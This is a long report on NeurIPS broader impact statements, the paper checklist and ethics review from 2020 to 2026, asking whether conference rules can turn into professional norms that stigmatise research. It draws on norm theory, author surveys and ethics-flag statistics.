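# Conference ethics review and impact statements as a source of professional norms in machine learning

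## What conferences control and how a professional norm forms

Most of today's artificial intelligence comes from machine learning, the branch of computer science concerned with systems that learn from data. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at large annual conferences, where a committee of their peers selects the papers. Since 2020 several of these conferences have asked authors to discuss the social effects of their work, and reviewers can refer a troubling paper to others who review only its ethics. A harder question is whether the same system could make it disreputable to work towards an uncontrolled superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would far exceed humans at nearly all cognitive tasks and that its developers could not reliably direct or stop. The answer depends on what a conference can give or withhold, and on how disapproval spreads through a profession.

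### Why the field publishes at conferences

A venue is a conference or journal that selects and publishes papers. Among the leading venues, NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) cover machine learning as a whole. ACL (the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics) covers language, and CVPR (the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition) covers images and video.

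In most sciences a journal article counts for far more than a conference talk. Computing reversed this in the early 1980s. Moshe Vardi, then editor-in-chief of *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main computing society, wrote there in 2009 that he knew of no other scientific community that treats the conference as its primary place of publication. The usual defence is speed. *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, a 1999 memo from the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments, gave the time to print as seven months for a conference and one to two years for a journal. It also counted four or five evaluations per conference paper, against two or three at a journal, and valued the chance to present the work to peers.

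Vardi doubted the defence, because physicists get speed by posting preprints (papers put online before or without peer review) and *Science* typically reached a decision within two months. He also thought that program committees' reviewing, done under time pressure, "does not rise to the level of careful refereeing", and that only a small fraction of conference papers ever got a journal version. If he was right about that last point, the conference usually makes the final formal decision on a paper, and no later journal review can catch an ethical problem that the conference missed.

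### Who decides on a paper

Authors submit a paper, without their names on it, by a fixed deadline. Several reviewers score it and write comments, and the authors reply. An area chair, a more senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers, weighs the reviews and replies and recommends a decision, which senior area chairs and then the program chairs confirm or change. The reviewers and chairs together make up the program committee. When a reviewer flags a paper on ethical grounds, ethics reviewers join the discussion, but they only advise. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) reports that at NeurIPS 2021 the area chair considered the ethics reviews alongside the technical ones and made the decision.

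A handful of people write the rules at NeurIPS, and thousands of reviewers, who are largely authors themselves, apply them, so a rule that most reviewers find silly will not get much enforcement. In its fact sheet, NeurIPS (2025) counted 21,921 technical reviewers, 1,985 area chairs, 240 senior area chairs and 641 ethics reviewers, or about one ethics reviewer for every 34 submissions. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the main track received 21,575 valid submissions and accepted 5,290 of them (24.52%). Decisions mostly followed the reviewers' scores. The program chairs checked many of the outliers by hand but did not have time to check them all.

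Conference organizers can reject a paper on procedural grounds without involving reviewers, which researchers call desk rejection. Under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, for example, falsely declaring conflicts of interest to influence who reviews a paper may lead to rejection without review. Organizers can also make requests of authors. The NeurIPS (2026) newsletter reported in October 2026 that authors are now asked for a plain-language summary if their paper is accepted.

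### What acceptance is worth

A leading conference provides publicity and certification, a signal that competent people judged the work good. The 2011 essay *Journals For Certification, Conferences For Rapid Dissemination*, in Communications of the ACM, rated certification from a leading conference as equal to that from a leading journal in many parts of computer science. It also predicted that once every paper was in a free online archive, standing out would matter more and certification would be one of the best ways to do it. The essay expressed the hope that journals would take over certification, but in machine learning conferences have kept that role.

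Careers in computing research depend on conference publication. *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), the Computing Research Association's current advice to universities, calls peer-reviewed conferences the primary publication venue and ranks them "on par with or preferred to journals". It adds that in some areas an entire doctorate yields two or three papers, while in others a student may publish several a year. Where papers are so few, one rejection can set a student back by much of a year. Departments act on this advice. For example, Swarthmore College's *CS Department Tenure Guidelines* describe conferences as the typical premier venue, and the department sends the association's document to the committee that decides on tenure.

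Conferences do not have a monopoly on reputation. The 1999 memo treated letters from peers as the primary direct evidence of a researcher's impact and called publication "useful, but not definitive". Amato and colleagues argue that software, datasets, benchmarks and "early dissemination" should also count. A researcher whose paper NeurIPS rejects can still become well known for widely used software, which employers outside universities may value more than a NeurIPS paper.

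### Norms, stigma, laws and company policies

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, a standard work in political science, define a norm as a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity. In a professional norm, that identity is membership of the profession. They borrow a formula from the political scientist James Fearon: "Good people do (or do not do) X in situations A, B, C". People recognize a breach by the disapproval or stigma it brings. Stigma here means that a person or a kind of work loses standing because colleagues regard it as disreputable.

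A researcher who invents experimental results may not have committed a crime if no public money was involved. The university can dismiss the researcher under its own policy, but that policy does not apply at the next job. Colleagues everywhere, however, think less of someone who fakes data. The state enforces a law on everyone in its territory, and a company enforces its policy on employees for as long as they stay. Only colleagues enforce a professional norm, so it can reach people whom no single employer or government covers, but it works only if those colleagues actually disapprove.

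By this standard, a conference rule is not yet a norm. It binds only the people who submit, and only for that submission, and they may comply without caring about its purpose.

### Two accounts of how norms spread

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, people with strong convictions, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade others, usually through an organization. If they win over a critical mass, the norm reaches a tipping point and cascades. More states then adopt it with little domestic pressure, because they want to be seen as legitimate, to conform and to be well regarded. In the last stage, members internalize the norm and stop discussing it. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to spread to twenty states, and about 48 more adopted it in the next twenty years. Many norms never reach the tipping point, and Finnemore and Sikkink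 concede that nobody has a theory of why tipping happens or a way to predict it.

Their observations about which norms succeed are more relevant to AI than the stages are. The most important actors are those "without which the achievement of the substantive norm goal is compromised". France and Britain, which made land mines, were critical to banning them, while a state that neither made nor used them was not. Clear and specific norms probably do better than ambiguous ones. Norms against bodily harm to innocent people spread well, especially when the causal chain from act to harm is short. These observations come from the study of states, of which there are fewer than two hundred, so the rule of thumb that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before a third of states adopt it may not carry over to tens of thousands of researchers.

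Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organizations in the same field end up looking alike. Powell had seen colorfully dressed students change into muted business clothes just before job interviews, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*. The pair's 1983 article, later reprinted as DiMaggio and Powell (2000), *The iron cage revisited*, names three processes that make organizations alike. In the coercive process, organizations give in to others they depend on. In the mimetic process, organizations that are unsure what to do copy a respected peer. In the normative process, members of a profession who had the same training and belong to the same networks bring the same ideas of proper practice to every organization that hires them.

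Universities have institutional review boards, committees that must approve research on human subjects before it begins. These boards were historically rare in computer science. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that by 2021 several computer networking conferences, including SIGCOMM, required such approval for research involving users or their data. These conferences also reserved the right to judge the ethics themselves.

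In 2015 the rule was still at the stage Finnemore and Sikkink call emergence. That year SIGCOMM's committee considered a study of internet censorship that had used the browsers of thousands of people around the world, without their knowledge or consent, to test which websites would load. After long debates the committee published the paper with a statement at its head that flagged the ethical controversy. The objectors had a platform but no agreement behind them. In the next stage, a cascade, other conferences would adopt the rule without a scandal of their own. Once the rule was internalized, it would no longer occur to anyone to run such a study without approval. Prunkl and colleagues describe ethical rejections at these conferences as rare and opinion about the committees' role as mixed, which puts the norm short of a cascade.

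DiMaggio and Powell's account depends less on people believing in the norm. Under coercive pressure, a company laboratory whose staff want to publish would set up a review board because the conference demands one. Under mimetic pressure, the organizers of a new conference would copy SIGCOMM's wording because they need some wording. Normative pressure comes from psychologists and neuroscientists who work with AI researchers and bring the habit of seeking ethical approval with them. There is some direct evidence for this, since Prunkl and colleagues credit the spread of review boards in computing partly to research that overlaps with fields that already had them.

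*Testing the Strength of the Iron Cage* (Heugens and Lander, 2007) pooled the empirical studies and found strong support for imitation, but mixed support for the coercive and normative processes. I read this as a reason to doubt that conferences will change people's minds. Conferences probably copy the wording of each other's rules quite easily, but the disapproval of breaking a rule, which would give it force, may not spread with the wording.

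### What "disreputable" would look like

An outsider who hears that some kind of research has become disreputable should be able to check the claim. Four signs would do:

- Program committees refuse papers because of what the work is, even when the technical reviews are good.
- Organizers withdraw invitations to speak, or quietly stop sending them.
- Supervisors steer doctoral students towards other topics, because this one would hurt them on the job market.
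- People who do the work anyway hide it or excuse it: they leave it off the CV, give it a blander name, or open the paper with a defence.

Excuses may be the easiest sign of a norm to find, because they are written down. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that when the United States explained why it had to keep land mines in South Korea, it showed that it recognized the emerging norm against them, since without the norm it would have had nothing to explain.

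Refusals are harder to interpret, because a venue that refuses no papers of a certain kind may face either a complete taboo or no taboo at all, and only the other signs can show which. In its first fifty years, the journal *International Organization* published only one article on any issue related to women or gender. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that its editors may not have had to reject any others, since under a strong norm it does not occur to authors to write on the topic or submit.

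Stigma can also come from readers once a paper is published. After *PNAS* published a study of "emotional contagion" through social networks, pressure from the research community led the journal to attach an editorial expression of concern, as Prunkl and colleagues recount.

### Five conditions for a rule to create stigma

A venue can write a rule quickly, but whether the rule makes any conduct disreputable depends on five conditions. The list is this report's own and nobody has tested it, though it draws on Finnemore and Sikkink's point that writing a norm into an organization's rules helps by clarifying what counts as a violation and by coordinating sanctions. The list covers only how a formal rule can lead to stigma. Norms can also spread without one, as women's suffrage did in much of the world.

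Suppose a conference bans papers that use a withdrawn dataset, such as a collection of photographs that its creators took down because the people in them had never agreed to appear. NeurIPS did something similar in 2020, when it accepted some flagged papers only on condition that their authors changed them, in some cases by removing problematic datasets.

1. The rule covers the work. A dataset has a name, so the ban is easy to write. It has gaps all the same. A new paper may build on a model that somebody else trained on the photographs years ago, and the organizers have to decide whether that counts.

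2. People notice breaches. Authors normally name their datasets, because readers want to compare results, and a reviewer can spot a banned name in a minute. An author who renames a subset of the photographs will probably get through.

3. A breach costs something. Rejection costs the authors months. If the conference lets them rerun the experiments on other data, the price falls to a few weeks of work, which may be enough to change a habit but is unlikely to damage anyone's standing.

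4. The cost follows the work elsewhere. If the authors can send the same paper to the next conference and get it in, they have lost some time and nothing else. The ban starts to look like a norm when other venues adopt it, or when a hiring committee asks a candidate about the photographs.

5. The people doing the work submit to the venue. A doctoral student in computer vision has little choice. A company that trains a face recognition product on the photographs, and never sends a paper anywhere, loses nothing under the ban, however well the other four conditions hold. It stands where the makers of land mines stood in the campaign against them: it is the party whose conduct the norm most needs to change.

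## How the 2020 impact statement became a checklist

The demand that machine learning authors discuss the social effects of their work started with *It's Time to Do Something*, a 2018 post by Brent Hecht and eleven co-authors on a blog of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). According to Liu and colleagues, it proposed that researchers discuss both the good and the bad consequences for society in the papers they submit. Prunkl and colleagues, who cite the post, say researchers normally stress only the benefits. Reviewers were well placed to change this habit because almost everyone who wants a career in the field has to pass peer review.

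Researchers held a workshop on the ethics and governance of AI at NeurIPS in 2018, and similar ones in the years that followed. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) describes a reproducibility program that the conference introduced in 2019, which included a code submission policy and a checklist that authors filled in for each paper. NeurIPS was therefore using a checklist before it introduced the 2020 impact statement, which a checklist later replaced.

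### What authors had to write in 2020

Early in 2020 the organizers announced that every submission must contain a broader impact statement, a section on the possible social consequences of the work, good and bad. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) quotes the call for papers, which asked for a discussion of the work's "ethical aspects and future societal consequences". The organizers wanted authors to consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as useful applications. The statement did not count towards the page limit.

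Prunkl and colleagues compare the NeurIPS requirement with those in other fields. Institutional review boards look mainly at the effects on a study's participants. Funders such as the US National Science Foundation ask applicants about wider effects, but their criteria focus on benefits. NeurIPS asked about the immediate and distant harms and benefits of nearly all kinds of work. It asked at submission, when the research was finished, so an author who noticed a serious problem while writing the statement could do little except describe it.

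The conference let researchers write that a statement was not applicable if their paper was very theoretical. It gave everyone else little help beyond links to the Hecht proposal, two unofficial guides and a 2019 paper that happened to end with a similar statement.

It was also unclear how a poor statement would affect a paper's chances. The organizers' FAQ assured authors that no paper would be rejected solely because of its statement, but the organizers also told reviewers to check whether the statement was adequate. The call for papers added that NeurIPS might reject a submission "for ethical considerations". Nanayakkara and colleagues think these passages invited confusion, and they seem to be right, since even specialists disagree about them. Liu and colleagues write that a purely ethical rejection became possible only in 2021, which is hard to reconcile with the wording of the 2020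 call.

### What the 2020 statements contained

The program chairs reported that about 9% of submissions had no impact statement and that most authors wrote about 100 words. All accepted papers had to include a statement in their final version, which gave researchers a complete set to study.

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, extracted the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers and matched them with the authors' employers, countries and subject areas. The average statement was 169 words long, about a paragraph, and the shortest ones read "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a general-purpose large language model released in 2020. OpenAI, a frontier lab (a company that builds the most capable general AI models), wrote this much even though a paragraph would have satisfied the rule.

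Ashurst and colleagues also counted the papers whose authors effectively declined to write a statement. They treated anything over 60 words as an attempt, read the 361 shorter statements by hand, and labelled 185 papers, or 10%, as opt-outs. They counted 45 of the 74 ambiguous short statements as opt-outs, so a stricter or looser reading would put the share between about 7% and 11%. The opt-out rate varied a lot by subject but little by where the authors worked. It was 11% for purely academic papers, 9% for those with both academic and company authors, and 7% for those from companies alone.

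| Subject area | Accepted papers | Opted out | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |

Optimization here means the mathematics of training, so researchers who improve training were among the most likely to see nothing to discuss. However, three quarters of the theory papers included some kind of statement, even though NeurIPS had told theorists they did not have to write one.

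Authors often wrote about the privacy, fairness, robustness and safety of systems. On average, they used synonyms of "positive" 4.6 times per statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times, and they wrote about strengths twice as often as limitations. Ashurst and colleagues interpret this as a sign that authors tend to emphasize the positive. The evidence is weak, because both words have technical uses in machine learning (a classifier produces false positives) and an author who writes "we foresee no negative impact" adds to the negative count.

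Reading the statements gives better evidence than counting words. Nanayakkara and colleagues took the accepted papers in random order, read their statements and sorted passages into themes until, at 300, new statements added little. One person did the sorting, and her co-authors met periodically to check it. Some authors were specific. One team discussed how its method might affect parole decisions, and another discussed the environmental cost of networks it had already trained. Others named a field of application without explaining what would happen there, or argued that the consequences were hard to discuss because they depended on the use. One team called ethical problems with real data an "indirect (and unpredictable) side-effect" of its work. Some authors listed only benefits. Those who admitted a weakness often chose a technical one, such as a guarantee that fails when an assumption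 fails, and did not always explain who would suffer.

### What authors thought of the requirement

Abuhamad and Rheault surveyed 50 researchers for *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020), of whom 74% had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year. They recruited through mailing lists, Slack channels and social media and did not check whether the respondents were representative of the field, so the percentages are only a rough guide. The great majority of submitters had spent less than two hours on the statement. More than 75% believed that reviewers had ignored it, and almost 90% found it unclear how anyone would judge it. Most of those who spent under an hour still had their papers accepted.

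Respondents were more evenly divided on whether "broader impact" was the right way to frame the requirement; 44% agreed and 56% did not. One valued it because it "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research". Another wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." A third respondent expected the statements "to become pro forma with time", since authors would be able to copy from earlier years. Respondents most wanted examples (92%), followed by guidelines.

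These answers bear on whether a conference rule can become a professional norm, because authors who think nobody reads the statement have no reason to fear a colleague's disapproval when they write a bad one. The rule met the first of the five conditions more or less by design, since it covered almost every paper. From the authors' point of view it failed the second and third, because they did not expect anyone to notice a breach or hold it against them.

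### The case for and against

Prunkl and colleagues set out the arguments in February 2021, a month before the organizers changed the rule. Their main argument in favour of impact statements is that researchers know their own methods, including where they break, and can therefore foresee some applications and dangers before anyone else. Regulation tends to lag behind new technology, but an early warning in a paper could help policymakers act sooner and prompt other researchers to work on a remedy. Taken together, the statements could show where the field agrees that a risk is real. Prunkl and colleagues also hope that writing statements will in time produce a generation of researchers who steer their work towards socially useful topics. If a disclosure rule can create a norm at all, it probably does so through this slow process, which one or two years of statements could hardly test.

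But they also argue that most computer science researchers have no training in forecasting social effects, which even specialists find hard. A short statement may trivialize the task by suggesting that a paragraph is enough. It may also falsely reassure readers, annoy authors so much that they turn against the whole subject, or teach them that ethics is a box to tick once the real work is done. Authors who work for companies also have a reason to play down risks, because an honest statement could embarrass their employer or create legal liability.

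Their best evidence comes from nanoscience. A British research council asked grant applicants to submit a register of their projects' risks, including environmental and social ones. Very few applicants addressed environmental impacts, and none addressed future social impacts. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews, they said they had no guidance and felt "out of their depth", while the applicants who engaged with larger impacts had brought in specialists from other disciplines. The study supports the critics on the quality of statements, but it also suggests that expert help at the start of a project could improve them.

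Prunkl and colleagues recommended that NeurIPS organizers explain the purpose of impact statements, publish examples and criteria, and give authors a reason to write them carefully, for instance by awarding prizes or allowing papers to be rejected for unsatisfactory statements. Even with these changes, they thought success was "by no means guaranteed".

### Why the organizers changed the rule

The four program chairs for 2021, Beygelzimer and colleagues, gave their reasons in a blog post that March. They had read feedback from a survey of 2020 authors, followed a workshop on broader impacts, looked at what other communities were doing and consulted researchers inside and outside NeurIPS. They concluded that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how to discuss it. The chairs also wanted authors to think about these matters while writing the paper, and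 to have as little extra work as possible.

The chairs replaced the impact statement with the paper checklist, a list of questions on reproducibility, ethics and social impact that authors answer yes, no or not applicable. They built it into the paper template, so it appeared at the end of every submission. One question was "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors could answer "no" without fear of rejection, and the chairs promised to tell reviewers to reward candour about harms. Authors no longer needed a separate section on impact, but any discussion of harms had to fit within the page limit. The chairs raised that limit from eight pages to nine, hoping authors would use the extra space for this discussion.

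Similar reasoning had led UK Research and Innovation, a public funding body, to drop a section on impact from its grant applications, because it wanted applicants to build impact into the project itself. The checklist met two of the complaints that Prunkl and colleagues had recorded, since it gave authors more guidance and took less of their time. It did not address the incentive to play down risks, and it replaced a statement that critics had feared would become a box-ticking exercise with an actual list of boxes. The chairs were responding to authors, who also supply most of the reviewers. This is a good way to get a rule that authors will follow, but it also gives them a large say in how much the rule demands.

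The page limit may have mattered as much as the checklist itself. In 2020 a paragraph about harms took an author's time but no space from the rest of the paper. From 2021 it took the place of a result or a figure, and an author with a full extra page could fill it with experiments.

### What happened to the statements in 2021

Once the section became voluntary, about two thirds of authors left it out. Liu and colleagues searched the text of the accepted papers of 2021 for phrases such as "broader impact" and "negative impact", and checked by hand a dozen of the papers in which the search had found nothing. They found a discussion of social impact in 768 papers, or 32.9%. In 2020 every accepted paper had contained a statement, and Ashurst and colleagues counted 90% that made some attempt at one. The methods differ, and the search may have missed a few papers that discussed harms in other words,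 but these differences can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

The discussions that remained in the main text were also shorter, with a median of 113 words, down from 136 in 2020. The real drop is probably larger, because the 2020 figure includes statements that said only that the question did not apply.

Liu and colleagues read a random sample of 231 statements, 30% of the total. Although the 2021 question concerned only harms, 36% of these statements discussed benefits, some of them exclusively. About 8% asserted that theoretical work has no social impact. Another 14% described malicious users, typically people who make fake videos or spy on others, and presented them as beyond the authors' control. Only 11% proposed a way to reduce a harm, and five papers (2%) had carried one out. One of those five had devised an approximation that required less computation, to reduce the energy used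 in training.

Many authors passed the responsibility on. They told practitioners to take "care", left the problem to future work, or argued that every paper in the subfield shared it. A team working on clustering, a method for sorting data into groups, wrote that such methods raise questions of fairness and privacy but that its own paper added nothing new. Finnemore and Sikkink reason that people who make excuses show that they recognize a norm. This has some merit here, because nobody forced these authors to write anything, but they recognized only a duty to mention harms, not a duty to avoid causing them. Liu and colleagues worry that the exercise may backfire, since an author who writes a paragraph explaining that the consequences are outside their control may come to believe it more firmly.

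### What ethics reviewers asked for

For 2021, researchers could also see what happened when someone objected to a paper on ethical grounds. Liu and colleagues collected every public ethics review, 96 reviews of 50 papers. The collection leaves out 215 rejected papers whose ethics reviews stayed private, so it probably shows the more favorable side of the process.

Reviewers raised a substantive concern, such as racial bias, surveillance or a dubious dataset, in seven in ten reviews, and pointed out a missing document, such as approval for research on human subjects, in about two in ten. They recommended that authors add something to the paper in 64 of the 96 reviews and remove something in six. They asked authors to describe a problem (51%) about twice as often as they asked them to reduce it (27%).

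Authors replied to 56 reviews and accepted at least some of the suggestions in every reply. They also defended their work, pointing to benefits the reviewer had overlooked in 15 replies and narrowing their claims in 12, for example by insisting that their model was meant for research and not for products. One team agreed to drop an image collection that its creators had withdrawn, and explained that it had used the images "simply because" an earlier published paper had. This is the most encouraging exchange in the study, because one reviewer's remark was enough to stop a bad habit that had spread by imitation, at least in that paper. However, authors had already seen their technical scores when the ethics reviews arrived, and unless the acceptance was conditional, nobody checked before the decision that they had kept their promises.

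In 14 reviews, the ethics reviewer said that the problem belonged to a whole field, and some treated this as a reason not to hold it against the paper. One wrote of two large image datasets that the question of their use "should not be assigned to a single set of authors". This is a fair point about any one paper, but if every reviewer follows it, a harm to which the entire field contributes will never count against any paper.

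### The checklist in 2026

NeurIPS has since revised the checklist, and in 2023 it replaced its 2021 ethics guidelines with a Code of Ethics. The 2026 template contains sixteen items, the first eight of which concern the soundness and reproducibility of the results. In the ninth, authors state whether their research conforms, "in every respect, with the NeurIPS Code of Ethics". Answering N/A means that the author has not read the code, and an author who answers "no" must explain the special circumstances.

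The tenth item comes directly from the 2020 statement. Authors state whether the paper discusses "both potential positive societal impacts and negative societal impacts of the work performed". The 2021 question had left out the positive impacts. The guidelines cover harms from a system that works as intended, from one that gives wrong results and from deliberate misuse, with examples that include disinformation, surveillance and unfair decisions. Under the same guidelines, authors do not have to discuss what a generic training algorithm might speed up, which matters a good deal for general capability work. According to the 2026 NeurIPS handbook, authors need no section on broader impacts.

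| | 2020 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What authors must submit | A broader impact statement | A completed checklist | A completed checklist, on pain of desk rejection |
| Form | Prose, outside the page limit | Yes, no or n/a, with an optional justification | Yes, no or N/A, with a justification of one or two sentences |
| Where readers see it | In the published paper | In the submission, and in the published paper only if the authors keep it | In the published paper |
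| Must authors name harms? | Yes, unless the work is very theoretical | No, though NeurIPS encourages it | No, but they must explain why they did not |
| Effect on acceptance | A weak statement could not sink a paper by itself, though ethical objections could | "No" is not a ground for rejection; chairs may reject on ethical grounds in extreme cases | "No" is generally not a ground for rejection; reviewers weigh the answers, and chairs may still reject in extreme cases |

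NeurIPS dropped the requirement to write about harms in 2021 and has not restored it, but several other requirements have become stricter. The 2021 and 2022 guidelines let authors answer checklist questions without justification. Authors must now justify every answer, including N/A, and NeurIPS publishes the completed checklist with the paper. An author who believes the work has no social impact must therefore say so publicly under their own name, which exposes them more than an unexplained tick did in 2021.

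Enforcement has also grown, but it mostly concerns whether the checklist is included. Organizers desk-reject a paper if its authors delete the checklist, but not if they answer N/A to the tenth item and add that the work is foundational. Reviewers can still take the content into account. On the 2026 scale, a paper deserves one of the top two scores only if it has "no unaddressed ethical considerations". The handbook gives failure to discuss dual use (the possibility that others will turn a method to harm) as an example of a clear concern, for which a reviewer may ask for changes or recommend rejection. This is in tension with the assurance that "no" is generally harmless, and the effect of an honest "no" presumably depends on the reviewer.

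The Code of Ethics also brought penalties that the 2020 rule lacked. For a violation, NeurIPS may withdraw a paper after publication, inform the authors' institutions and pass their names to sister conferences. Of the five conditions, this comes closest to meeting the fourth, that the penalty follows the work elsewhere. Failing to disclose a harm could in principle violate the code's instruction to be open about "known or anticipated consequences", but the organizers would have to show that the authors had anticipated the harm, and authors who never wrote about harms leave little evidence either way.

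## How papers are flagged and judged at NeurIPS

The penalties in the Code of Ethics apply only if someone notices that a paper violates it. At NeurIPS, the scientific reviewers are the first people responsible for noticing violations, and the best available data, from 2021, suggest that they do so inconsistently.

### From a ticked box to a decision

In 2026 reviewers had from May 29 to June 25 to write their reviews, according to the NeurIPS (2026) guidelines for the Evaluations and Datasets track, which shares the main track's calendar. The review form includes a question on ethical concerns. A reviewer who has none, or only very minor ones, ticks the first box. A reviewer with a serious concern flags the paper by ticking one or more of eight categories: human subjects; data privacy, copyright and consent; data quality and representativeness; safety and security; discrimination and bias;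 deception and harassment; environmental impact; and human rights, including surveillance.

Reviewers use a separate box for a clear major concern on which they need no expert advice. NeurIPS tells them to raise such concerns with the area chair instead of requesting an ethics review. One of its examples is a paper on making autonomous weapons more lethal, since the Code of Ethics bars research with that primary goal. The program committee therefore handles the clearest cases itself and sends the doubtful ones to ethics reviewers.

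According to the form, a reviewer who flags a paper for ethics review is saying that it has potential problems that would justify rejection "if they are substantiated". Area chairs can also flag papers. NeurIPS asks reviewers not to lower their score before the ethics review, presumably so that a paper does not lose points for an unconfirmed problem.

Ethics reviewers volunteer through an online form. The 2026 call asked each of them to take up to five papers, either in the main period from July 6 to 20 or in an emergency period that ran until August 13 (NeurIPS, 2026). In 2021, Bengio, Raji and colleagues chaired the process and assigned each flagged paper to two ethics reviewers. They used an algorithm to match papers with reviewers' expertise while keeping the heaviest individual workload as light as possible (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021, *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics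 Review Process*).

NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024) treat a flag as a claim that an ethical concern exists, which the ethics reviewer has to "validate or disprove". The ethics reviewer also looks for problems nobody flagged, judges whether the authors have done enough to reduce the risk, though they do not have to eliminate it, and can suggest further measures. NeurIPS expects some flags to be unfounded, and asks ethics reviewers to consider whether a concern depends on their own culture.

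Authors can read the ethics review and reply to it, but they are not told who wrote it. They first write a response of up to 10,000 characters to each review, then discuss the paper with the reviewers and the area chair, who afterwards continue the discussion without them. Authors cannot upload a revised paper during this exchange, so they can only promise an ethics reviewer that they will change it.

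The timing of ethics reviews has improved since 2021, when authors received them only during the discussion, after the initial response period. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) introduced a pilot for 2026 in which area chairs write an initial meta-review before authors respond, listing the points that could change the decision. The main ethics review period closed two days before these meta-reviews were due, so area chairs had a little time to add an ethical problem to the list.

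### A review without the power to punish

In its 2026 call, NeurIPS describes the main reviews as "the sole decision-making process" for accepting or rejecting papers and says that ethics review is "not a disciplinary or punitive process". Ethics reviewers only advise, and the program chairs reserve rejection on ethical grounds for gross violations. When they have rejected papers on these grounds, they have given the authors detailed guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

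Ethics can still affect the decision directly, because NeurIPS also expects the main reviewers to apply the Code of Ethics. On the 2026 scale, "unaddressed ethical considerations" is one of two example reasons for a strong reject, the lowest score. A reviewer who objects to a paper on ethical grounds can therefore mark it down without flagging it, and if it is rejected, it will look like any other rejection. Nobody outside the conference can tell how often this happens, so the number of official ethical rejections probably undercounts the papers rejected partly on ethical grounds.

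NeurIPS also does not publicly label flagged submissions. An ethics review becomes public only if the paper is accepted and its authors choose to release it, whereas the technical reviews of accepted papers are always public. The organizers want to limit authors' exposure, which is reasonable when many flags are mistaken. However, this also means that colleagues rarely learn about a flag, and so rarely think less of someone for it. The rules are not meant to stigmatize researchers. Bengio and colleagues described the reviews as "educational, not prohibitive", and a year later the next ethics chairs wrote that the conference should set norms that guide researchers and not impose penalties.

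Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), the chairs who ran the process, write in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* that Microsoft, Stanford and the AI company DeepMind had started their own ethics reviews and cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus. The chairs had some interest in claiming this influence, and they give no details. If they are right, other organizations copied the procedure even though it punished almost nobody, which fits the strong evidence for imitation that Heugens and Lander found.

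### The record since 2020

NeurIPS has reported on its ethics reviews in a different format nearly every year. The table collects the main figures. The totals for 2022 to 2024 include the track for datasets and benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems), which the 2021 and 2025 totals leave out.

| Year | Submissions | Papers flagged | Share | Ethics reviewers | Reported outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
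| 2020 | 9,467 | 13 sent to advisers | – | – | 4 rejected, 7 conditionally accepted |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% | 105 | 1 rejected, 8 conditionally accepted |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 500 or 474 | 4.6% or 4.4% | 128 | 4 dataset papers recommended for rejection or conditional acceptance |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.8% | 396 | None |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | 5.5% | 377 | None |
| 2025 | 21,575 | No count in the fact sheet | – | 641 | None |

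The 2020 count of 13 papers is not comparable with the later counts. Prunkl and colleagues report that in that pilot year the organizers sent a flagged paper to the ethics advisers only if its technical reviews were strong. Eleven of the 13 were rejected or had to be changed, in some cases by revising the impact statement.

In 2021 the organizers sent every flagged paper to ethics review, whatever its technical prospects, because they wanted all authors to benefit from the advice. (Their post gives the total as 265 in one place and 264 in another.) Of these papers, 250 received at least one ethics review and 202 received two, and authors replied to 140 of the 452 reviews. All eight conditionally accepted papers got in. The program chairs rejected one paper because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the final version was due. This was the only official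 rejection for ethical reasons among about nine thousand main-track submissions. One paper in the datasets track, which joined the process late, was also rejected partly on ethical grounds.

Two sources give different counts of the papers flagged in 2022. Luccioni and colleagues counted 419 in the main track and 81 in the datasets track, or 500 in all. A year later, NeurIPS (2023) gave 362 and 112, or 474 in all, in its reflections on ethics review. Neither post explains the difference, and the later one labels its statistics preliminary. Between 2022 and 2023, the number of flagged papers was almost unchanged by the first count (500 to 502) and rose by 6% by the second. The share of submissions flagged fell by either count.

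Luccioni and colleagues examined the datasets track more closely. Of its 81 flagged papers, 31 had confirmed problems, which they rated as minor in two cases, serious in 25 and severe in four. They recommended rejecting or conditionally accepting the four severe cases and left the decision to the track's chairs, but do not report what the chairs decided.

The 2021 and 2023 posts also break down the main track's flags by area. A paper can appear in several rows.

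| Area | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | 34 | 47 | 122 |
| Privacy and security | 51 | 63 | 91 |
| Inadequate evaluation of data and algorithms | 22 | 35 | 83 |
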